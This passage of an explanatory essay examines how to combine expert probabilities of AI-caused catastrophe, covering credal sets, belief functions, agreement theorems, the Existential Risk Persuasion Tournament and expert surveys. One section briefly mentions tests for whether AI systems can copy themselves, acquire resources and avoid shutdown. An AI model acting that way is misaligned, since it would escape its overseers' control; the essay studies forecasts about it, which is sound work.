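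If the expert misread the question about the wider category, the right correction is to leave extinction at 10% and raise the answer for the wider category, perhaps to 15%. If 10% was a hasty answer, 5% for both might be closer. Averaging the two answers to get 7.5% treats them as equally trustworthy and produces a number the expert never gave. That number could still be a reasonable input to a pool, just as the average of two readings from an unreliable thermometer is a reasonable estimate of the temperature. But it is the analyst's estimate of the expert's opinion, and the answers don't justify calling it the expert's credence.

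The choice between least squares and averaging the log-odds matters little when the answers are 5% and 10%, but it matters a great deal for the two formats in the public survey. Suppose one person says 2% in the first format and 1 in 30 million in the second. Least squares gives 1%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1 in 38,000. These results differ by a factor of almost 400, for the same reason that the mean and the logarithmic pool differ for the panel. Neither method can show which answer the person would keep after seeing both, but an interviewer could show them both answers and ask.

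## Should the disagreement be kept as a range?

Five experts who all answered 19.2% would have the same mean as this panel, whose answers run from 0.1% to 70%. Reporting the range distinguishes the two groups. Philosophers and statisticians have also worked out how to pool, update and act on ranges, so a range can do more than describe the disagreement.

People who keep the disagreement as a range usually work with a credal set, which is a set of probability functions that together represent one opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have precise probabilities. The range for an event runs from the lowest probability any member gives it to the highest.

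### What a range adds to a mean

Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while nobody has tossed a second coin or knows its bias. Someone who had to give a single probability of heads would probably say 50% for both. The philosopher James M. Joyce argues that this hides a difference in the weight of evidence, which is much greater for the first coin even though the balance of evidence is even for both. With a credal set, the same person can assign 50% to the first coin and every value from 0% to 100% to the second.

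A range also lets a group suspend judgment. A person with a precise probability always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable, but a group with a range can decline both. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler describe the ends of a range as prices. If a ticket pays $100 in the event of a catastrophe, everyone on the panel would buy it for 10 cents or less and sell it for $70 or more. Between those prices, the group would neither buy nor sell.

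The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguishes between the common ground people share when they start an inquiry and the agreement they may reach by the end of it. Adopting 19.2% would give the five experts neither, since none of them believed that figure beforehand and they have learned nothing new about AI. Levi compares agreements made this way to the results of voting or bargaining. The experts' common ground is only that the probability is at least 0.1% and at most 70%.

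Defenders of precise probabilities reply that a precise probability can also reflect the weight of evidence, through how much it changes when new evidence arrives. One more head hardly changes the probability for the coin with a hundred tosses, but it changes the probability for the other coin a lot. The width of a range is also a poor measure of how much evidence there is. A range can be wide because there is too little evidence, or because there is plenty and it conflicts, as when two reliable witnesses contradict each other. The panel's range could have either cause.

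### Keeping every expert's probabilities

Elkin and Wheeler include only the experts' own probability functions in the set. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, also include every weighted mean of those functions. For the panel, the first method gives five numbers, and the second gives every number from 0.1% to 70%.

Both methods satisfy marginalization and external Bayesianity. Among rules that return a single probability function for three or more outcomes, only dictatorial ones can satisfy both properties. The two methods also preserve unanimity and satisfy eventwise independence.

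Sets avoid the conflict. If the experts at 1% and 50% both receive the tenfold evidence, their range becomes 9.2% to 90.9%, whether they pool before or after updating. The linear pool's answer depended on the order because pooling after the update reset the experts' weights. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's set contains the weighted mean for every possible pair of weights, so changing the weights does not change the set. Their paper *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* extends this result to some other ways of revising probabilities.

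Stewart and Ojea Quintana had to restate the conditions to apply to sets, and they argue that the conditions are just as attractive in this form. That seems right, but it's also easier for a set to meet them. Elkin and Wheeler's set is a list of the experts' opinions, so it preserves whatever the experts agree on. Stewart and Ojea Quintana concede that, in a sense, their own method doesn't aggregate. Anyone who needs a single number still has to choose one, and the same theorems apply to any general rule for choosing it.

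Keeping the answers as a range doesn't combine the evidence behind them either. If two experts each say 20% because of separate evidence that together supports 36%, the range and the average are both just 20%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept this kind of result because private evidence isn't common ground until people share it. But the range may then not include the probability that the combined evidence supports.

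### Should the set include mixtures?

A set of probabilities is convex if it includes every weighted mean of its members. Levi favours convex sets because weighted means have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict", and people who suspend judgment shouldn't rule out possible resolutions. The drawback is that two events can be dependent under a weighted mean even when every expert considers them independent.

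The optimist gave each of two independent steps towards catastrophe a probability of 10%, and the pessimist gave each 90%. The equal mixture of their probabilities gives each step 50% but both steps together 41%, instead of the 25% that independence requires. Elkin and Wheeler's set leaves this mixture out, so the steps are independent under every probability function in the set. Elkin and Pettigrew therefore find that this set meets all the conditions on their list, while the convex set, which includes the mixture, fails to preserve independence.

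The convex set still preserves a weaker form of independence. Its range for the second step is 10% to 90% both before and after everyone learns that the first step has happened, even though the individual mixtures change. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that learning that one event has happened never changes the range for another if every expert considers the two independent.

Elkin and Wheeler allow convex sets but don't think rationality requires them. In their example, two meteorologists disagree about whether it will rain in Riga tomorrow and whether a biased coin will land heads today. One gives rain 40% and heads 20%, and the other gives rain 55% and heads 60%. Both consider the events independent, but averaging their opinions gives a 20.5% chance of both rain and heads, when independence would make it 19%. Someone who adopted the average should therefore pay a small amount to see the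 coin toss before forecasting the weather, which Elkin and Wheeler call absurd.

But they also describe a case where the dependence makes sense. Two urns have the same contents, either 99 red balls and one white or 99 white and one red. One person is sure that the balls are mostly red, and another is sure that they're mostly white. Each initially thinks that a draw from one urn gives no information about the other. Once the two people discover that they disagree, a draw from the first urn becomes strong evidence about the second, because it indicates who is right about both.

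The optimist and the pessimist are probably more like the people with the urns, because a general view about how hard AI is to control could explain both answers each expert gave. That makes 41% a reasonable opinion, and it would be odd to exclude it. However, Levi's convex set leaves out another plausible compromise, the experts' logarithmic pool.

### Ranges that evidence can't narrow

Suppose the panel of five receives evidence that everyone considers ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The range moves from 0.1–70% to about 1–96%. The experts' answers now span 95 percentage points instead of 70, even though all five interpreted the evidence in the same way and the gaps between them in log-odds haven't changed.

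Evidence would have to be more than 111 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to raise every panelist's probability above 10%. Bringing them all below 10% would require evidence more than 21 times as likely if catastrophe isn't coming as if it is.

An expert who gives a probability of 0% or 100% will keep it after seeing any evidence they had considered possible. A range of expert probabilities that runs from 0% to 100% therefore stays the same after updating, a problem called belief inertia. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had answers at both extremes, so its full range would have this problem. Using only the middle 90% of answers wouldn't solve it, because that range still starts at 0%.

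According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Walley accepted inertia as the natural result of starting from complete ignorance, while Susanna Rinard concludes that nobody should start there. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, suggests that inertia is a quite general problem for people who include every probability function compatible with their evidence. Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia doesn't affect a large class of credal sets.

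Even if nobody answers 0% or 100%, one extreme respondent can set an end of the range. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an expert who knows that the group will report a range and submits an extreme number to stretch it, perhaps producing a range of 1% to 99%. A mean limits how much one person among a thousand can distort the result, but a range doesn't, because it gives the answers no weights.

Robert Nau similarly objects that keeping everyone's opinions can only increase uncertainty as more people join, although a larger group should at least sometimes be more precise. Stewart and Ojea Quintana answer that common ground naturally shrinks as a group grows, and that people should reduce uncertainty through further inquiry instead of pooling. This is a good defence of the range as a starting point for discussion, but the range of a large survey is still not very informative.

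One response is to drop some of the probability functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed ranking them by reliability and ignoring those below a threshold. Another approach is to drop functions that gave the evidence too low a probability. On the panel, Expert E gave the tenfold evidence about seven times the probability that Expert A did. If the group dropped everyone who gave it less than a sixth of E's probability, it would lose A and B, and the updated range would be 34% to 96%. A threshold of a quarter would also exclude C, and the range would be 71% to 96%. Dropping experts narrows the range, but its lower end then depends on which threshold the group chooses.

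### When a test makes agreement disappear

New evidence can also turn a precise probability into a wide range, an effect called dilation. Suppose two experts agree that there is a 50% chance that an AI system has harmful goals. They plan a test that one considers 90% reliable and the other considers worthless. Their range becomes 10% to 50% if the system passes and 50% to 90% if it fails, so they will disagree whatever the result.

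Roger White uses a coin example to argue that dilation is a defect. Someone writes a statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads, and you know nothing about whether the statement is true. Before the toss, you give heads 50%. If the coin then lands with the statement facing up, it has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so your range for heads becomes 0% to 100%. You would end up with the same range if the negation had landed facing up. White objects that if you know you will have that range either way, you should have it already.

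The reply is that every member of the credal set updates correctly. Someone who is sure the statement is true should conclude that the coin landed heads, and someone who is sure it's false should conclude that it landed tails. The two results also leave you with different credal sets, even though the range for heads is the same. This reply is convincing for a group like the two experts, who disagree about what the test means, but less so for one person about to bet on heads, who might prefer not to see the coin.

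### Acting on a range

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a policy costing 10 units would certainly prevent it. The policy is worth adopting if the risk exceeds 10%, so D and E would support it and A, B and C would oppose it. Using the range to decide whether to adopt the policy requires a further rule.

Maximin compares the worst expected result of each option across the set. Using E's probability, the expected loss without the policy is 70 units, while the loss with the policy is 10, so maximin favours the policy. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best according to at least one member of the set. Here it permits both adopting and rejecting the policy, though Levi adds a way of breaking ties. A third rule uses the midpoint of the range, 35%, and also favours the policy. If the loss with the policy were 50 units instead of 10, the midpoint rule would favour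 rejecting it.

| Rule | Policy costs 10 | Policy costs 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | Adopt | Adopt |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either |
| Midpoint of the range | Adopt | Reject |

In this example, maximin depends entirely on E's answer, so it would justify paying up to 70 units even if the other four experts all said 0.1%. The midpoint depends only on A's and E's answers, and it is roughly half of E's because A's is close to zero. Neither rule uses the answers from B, C and D, so anyone who objects to the mean because it gives E too much influence should object even more to these rules.

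Whether the set includes mixtures can matter when there are more than two options. Suppose the options include a moderate policy that costs 12 units and halves the risk, and a full policy that costs 40 and removes it. The moderate policy is the best option only if the risk is between 24% and 56%. No panelist's answer is in that range, so E-admissibility rules the moderate policy out for the set of five numbers but permits it for the convex set. It seems strange to forbid a compromise policy just because no panelist holds a compromise opinion, which is a practical reason to include the mixtures.

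Adam Elga argued that ranges lead to bad decisions when choices come one after another. In his example, a coin has an unknown bias. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and another does the reverse. Under some decision rules, someone whose range for heads is 0% to 100% may refuse both bets, although taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Elga concluded that no decision rule for ranges could forbid this, but other philosophers found rules that do, as he acknowledged in an erratum. A government that considers AI policies one at a time might still make a similar mistake and reject two measures that together were certain to help.

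### Belief and Plausibility

Another proposal is to keep two numbers for each expert instead of one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, May 2026), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that single probabilities hide how much experts don't know. It recommends using Belief and Plausibility, two measures from a theory developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

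Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 17%. At most four sides can have one, so the Plausibility is 67%. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 33%.

Combining experts' probabilities requires deciding what the numbers mean. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. The remaining 85% and 80% could represent ignorance or evidence that no catastrophe will happen. If they represent evidence, multiplying the experts' support gives 3% for catastrophe and 68% for no catastrophe. The other 29% is conflict, the sum of each expert's support for catastrophe multiplied by the other's support for no catastrophe.

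Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 3/71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29%, or 32%.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% represent | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

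The multiplicative pool also gives 4.2% when the shared prior is 50%, so the method behind that figure likewise counts any answer below 50% as evidence against catastrophe. For the panel of five, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about one in 3.2 million if the remainders are evidence against catastrophe, and 77% if they are ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that give such varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming.

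Belief and Plausibility resemble the ends of a credal set's range, and every Belief function gives the lowest probabilities in some credal set. But the two theories combine experts differently. A credal set keeps the experts' opinions as they are, so the experts at 15% and 20% give a range of 15% to 20%. Dempster's and Yager's rules treat experts as independent sources whose evidence should accumulate, and Dempster's rule combines the same two answers into 4.2%, lower than either. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility may no longer be bounds on a probability after conflicting experts are combined.

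For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, partly because it is externally Bayesian. He explains this as meaning that experts can be combined in any order. The term normally means that pooling opinions and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling. The order of combining experts does matter in logarithmic pooling if each step weights the two opinions equally. Pooling A with B and then adding C gives 1.3%, but pooling A with C and then adding B gives 0.8%.

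Lohn's practical advice, which doesn't depend on any of these rules, is that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The answers could change how people understand a disagreement. Lohn shows that two groups whose probabilities of AI-caused extinction were 0.1% and 25% could both have had a Belief of 0.05%. They would then have agreed about the evidence for extinction and disagreed only about how much evidence there was against it.

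## Does discussion do better than averaging?

Discussion can combine evidence in a way that averaging can't. If the two experts who moved from 10% to 20% on separate evidence each inferred the strength of the other's evidence from the other's number, both would go to 36%. Real discussions about AI risk haven't worked this well. In the two most careful attempts, months of argument barely narrowed the disagreement.

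### When people can't agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior can't have different credences in an event if those credences are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both people know the credences, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

What the two people commonly know narrows the possibilities to some set. The first person's private information divides this set into parts, and that person's credence must be the same in every part, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. If it is 20% in every part, the shared prior gives the event 20% across the whole set. The same reasoning applies to the second person's credence. The prior can give the event only one probability across the set, so the two credences are equal.

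People can reach this point just by telling each other their probabilities. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that it is 3 or 4. Ann learns whether the number is in the range 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns whether it is in the range 1–4 or 5–8, or is exactly 9. The number is 1, so Ann says 1/3 and Ben says 1/2. Ann then says 1/3 again, and Ben changes his answer to 1/3 because he now knows that her range is 1–3. If her range had been 4–6, she would have learned from Ben's answer that the number was 4, and she would have said 100%. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that exchanges like this always end in agreement if there are finitely many possibilities.

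People can agree without having shared everything they know. For example, if two experts each see a different coin toss and have to estimate the probability that the tosses match, both say 50% immediately, and neither learns what the other saw.

The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about decisions that any one member of a group can take alone, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. It adds that obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard for people's honest estimates to become common knowledge. So two AI researchers can know each other's p(doom) and still disagree without either being irrational. They may have started from different priors, or may doubt that the other has weighed the evidence properly.

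### Averaging until everyone agrees

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simpler kind of discussion. Each person divides their trust among the members of the group, including themselves, and replaces their credence with an average weighted by that trust. The group then repeats this averaging with each new set of credences. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later defended a similar procedure as a way to reach a rational consensus. They argued that people who give a colleague some trust but refuse to average act as if they gave that colleague none.

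Suppose the expert at 1% places 80% of their trust in their own estimate and 20% in the other expert's, while the expert at 50% places 60% in their own and 40% in the other's.

| Round | First expert | Second expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 19.4% |
| Eventually | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The result is a linear pool of the original answers. With two people, each person's weight is the trust they receive from the other, divided by the total trust the two place in each other. Here the first expert's weight is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds. If the second expert gave the first only 5% instead of 40%, the first expert's weight would fall to a fifth and the consensus would rise to 40.2%. The second expert would gain influence by being more stubborn, without any change in the evidence.

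This procedure can't produce the 36% in the opening example, because averaging two estimates of 20% gives 20%. The later rounds are also hard to justify, since nobody learns anything new after the first. If people split into two camps that place no trust in each other, each camp settles on its own number.

### Sharing evidence and copying answers

Discussion helps most when people give their reasons. An expert who has found a flaw in a study can tell the others, who can then correct for it. But people can also copy one another's conclusions without learning the reasons, which economists call herding.

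Copying can even be rational for each person. Suppose people answer a yes/no question in turn, starting with no reason to favour either answer. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they go by their own clue. If the first two people both say yes, the third should say yes whatever their own clue suggests, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that should also say yes, so the group learns nothing from the remaining clues. A long line of such people settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. A secret majority vote among 101 of them would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

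Giving probabilities instead of yes/no answers helps only if listeners can work out the evidence behind each number, and few people could do that for a colleague's p(doom). If eight people in a group of ten have copied the other two, the average reflects only two people's evidence but appears to reflect ten people's.

### A tournament that paid people to persuade

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and others experts on particular risks. In a summary of the AI results, Hadshar describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts and wrote up their reasons in teams. The organizers gave prizes for good written reasons and, for dates after 2030, also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other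 participants will say. This gave each side a reason to understand the other, but a participant's score didn't depend on whether their own forecast of extinction was right.

At the end, the median forecasts were as follows.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
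| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that beliefs converged only slightly during the tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

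Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, for example as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. Among those who answered, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

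### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some critics thought the participants hadn't engaged enough with each other's arguments. The organizers tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each of them had a one-on-one call with someone from the other camp and tried to summarize that person's views.

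Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The last two rows below pool the two medians with equal weights.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
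| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |
| Mean of the two medians | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Logarithmic pool of the two medians | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Eight weeks of discussion changed the pooled figure by at most 2.5 points, less than the change of more than eight points from switching between the two pooling rules.

Even the small convergence depends on the measure. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, away from the concerned camp. Much of the movement had nothing to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI just after the release of GPT-4.

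Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the other side's own list. The lack of movement is also not unusual for an adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave more complicated answers.

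One participant in the AI project has complained that people routinely misread its results by quoting 0.12% as the superforecasters' p(doom). The participant pointed out that the question was about extinction, and that many sceptics thought AI would matter enormously without killing everyone. This participant's own p(doom) was 20% to 30%, but they put the chance of extinction below 5%. The complaint is largely right, although the question also covered some collapses nearly as severe as extinction. It left out futures in which billions of people survive without any control over what happens to them, which the 2023 survey of AI researchers counted as a catastrophe. The organizers had also chosen sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1%, so their median doesn't represent superforecasters in general.

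The camps' estimates were closer on a broader question, the chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad.

| Median probability | Concerned group | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

So part of the disagreement is about timing, and an average of p(doom) by 2100 doesn't show this. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%, above their 30% for the whole millennium. Anyone who added up the periods would conclude that the two camps agreed almost exactly.

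### What would change their minds?

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's views about the long-term risk. Nearly all would resolve by 2030. The participants and organizers proposed about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The question whose answer would reduce disagreement most was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

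Even this question would settle very little. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair of participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current probability of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that the tests find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Probability of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Probability of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

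If the tests find the abilities, Yael will become more worried and Blake's view will hardly change, so they will disagree more than they do now. If the tests don't find them, Yael will become less worried. The analysts combined the pair's probabilities that the tests will find the abilities using a logarithmic pool, which gives 22%. Using that figure, the analysts expect the 22.7-point gap between Blake and Yael to shrink by about one point.

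Some of this has a mathematical explanation. A coherent person's expected future credence equals their current one, so a sceptic at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later being above 1%.

The questions about other people's opinions are more revealing. The sceptics' most informative crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. If they did, the median sceptic's estimate would move to 1%. The concerned group's most informative crux due by 2030 was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would move to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers wouldn't change their estimate either way. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

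In DeGroot's terms, many sceptics place almost no trust in the researchers on the other side, so there is little reason to expect repeated discussion to produce a consensus. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that new evidence had appeared, so they probably didn't mean that they would simply copy their peers.

### Three rounds by questionnaire and one evening at Harvard

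The Delphi method is designed to let people share reasons without pressuring one another. Experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if society carries on as usual. The highest figure shown for the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

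These figures estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so they aren't estimates of p(doom). The categories also overlap, so the 24 figures can't be added together. Anonymity reduces pressure to conform but doesn't remove it, because experts can still see what most of the others said. If their answers draw closer over three rounds, they may have shared evidence or only copied one another.

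The study's introduction obscures a disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters. It says that forecasters in the persuasion tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters gave 0.38%.

Discussion moved people more at the Harvard talk in March 2026, where Kestin and Soares matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction. Kestin then raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them.

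| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised | Lowered | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who already knew the arguments changed their estimates less, as we would expect if people were responding to evidence, but they may also just have had firmer opinions. The experts' average fell because of only two people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt pressure to report a higher risk. The 29 people who raised their estimates had also all heard the same argument from the same person, so an average taken after the talk counts that argument many times.

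### Why they still disagree, and what that means for an average

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts disagreements about AI risk by whether they concern definitions, facts, causes or moral views. In the adversarial collaboration, agreeing on a definition narrowed the gap between the two sides but didn't close it. Their median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were still 32% and 1%.

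The camps may have different priors. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from how often less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents, have died out after humans arrived. If that is the whole explanation, sharing evidence won't bring the camps together. Evidence that both consider ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 1.2% and the concerned group's from 20% to 71%. The sceptics would need evidence about 200 times more likely if catastrophe is coming to reach the 20% where the concerned group ended.

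An average of the camps is then a compromise between two starting points. Someone who thinks one of them is right but can't tell which has a reason to use the mean, 10%. But nothing in the discussion supports giving the two starting points equal weight. Multiplying the camps' odds would be worse, because both camps have now seen much of the same evidence.

The camps also disagree about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. Suppose a sceptic thinks that catastrophe requires seven things to go wrong, each with a 40% chance given the ones before, which puts catastrophe at 0.16%. Someone in the concerned group might think that survival requires seven things to go right, each with a 97% chance, which puts catastrophe at 19%. Neither calculation has an obvious mistake, and each side understands the other's reasoning.

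In that case the camps interpret the same evidence differently, so external Bayesianity is no longer a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool. A better approach would be to find out which style of reasoning produces more accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute would like to study whether people who trust long arguments forecast more or less accurately than others. A difference in either direction would be a reason to give the camps unequal weights.

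A less flattering explanation is that nobody faces consequences for being wrong about 2100. Karger and colleagues say that the lack of convergence would be puzzling if participants were ideal Bayesians, but makes more sense if they looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought when there was less risk of being embarrassed by the result. In support, they report that people strongly worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. That pattern could also come from a sincere belief that the danger is decades away. The sceptics face no more risk of embarrassment over 2100 than anyone else, and the two groups in the tournament have so far been about equally accurate overall on questions that have resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential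 Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

If weak incentives have pushed the camps apart, averaging their estimates removes the error only if the truth lies midway between them. The midpoint is 10% if we average probabilities and 1.7% if we average log-odds, and the fact that people tend to look for confirming evidence gives no reason to expect the truth to be at either figure.

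## Whose probabilities should count, and how much?

Eight weeks of structured argument changed the median probability in both the sceptical and concerned camps by five percentage points or less. Asking a different group almost the same question can change the median more than fivefold.

| Who answered | When | Outcome and deadline | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 655 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
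| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Experts on a standing AI panel | May to June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| The same experts | May to June 2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
| AI experts in the persuasion tournament | 2022 | The same, with no assumption about progress | 12% |
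| Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament | 2022 | The same, with no assumption about progress | 2.13% |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |

The 59 leaders attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on existential risk, and agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. Their mean answer was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question they were asked didn't mention AI, so part of the 25% may come from other dangers. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to bring about and was thinking mostly of indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses.

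The 2% and 10% come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of the same experts. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The choice of scenario makes an even larger relative difference in the short run, with a median probability of catastrophe by 2030 of 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress.

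The tournament's experts gave a higher probability without assuming anything about progress than LEAP's experts gave assuming rapid progress. The organizers recruited the two groups differently. Those running the tournament looked for people who worked on particular existential risks, while LEAP's members in 2025 included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists.

The groups also can't be ranked from most to least worried, because their order depends on the disaster in question. In the tournament, superforecasters were far less worried than experts about extinction. But in LEAP, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance to a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

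### Who answers a survey of AI researchers?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 survey team collected the names of about 21,800 researchers and found working email addresses for 18,459. Of those, 2,778 (15%) responded. This is a respectable rate, since AI Impacts cites an analysis that predicts about 10% for invitation lists of this length, and a comparable survey of AI researchers got 4%.

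Still, nobody knows what the 85% who didn't answer think. If their average were 8%, the mean for everyone would be about 9% instead of 16.2%. If it were 25%, the mean would be about 24%. The survey's standard error of 0.6 points doesn't include this uncertainty.

The team took several steps to keep worried people from answering more often than others. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions. Only about 15% of the people who looked at any questions left without answering, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end, so few can have left because extinction was mentioned.

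Some groups were less likely to answer the survey. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the overall rate, and their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's results slightly more pessimistic.

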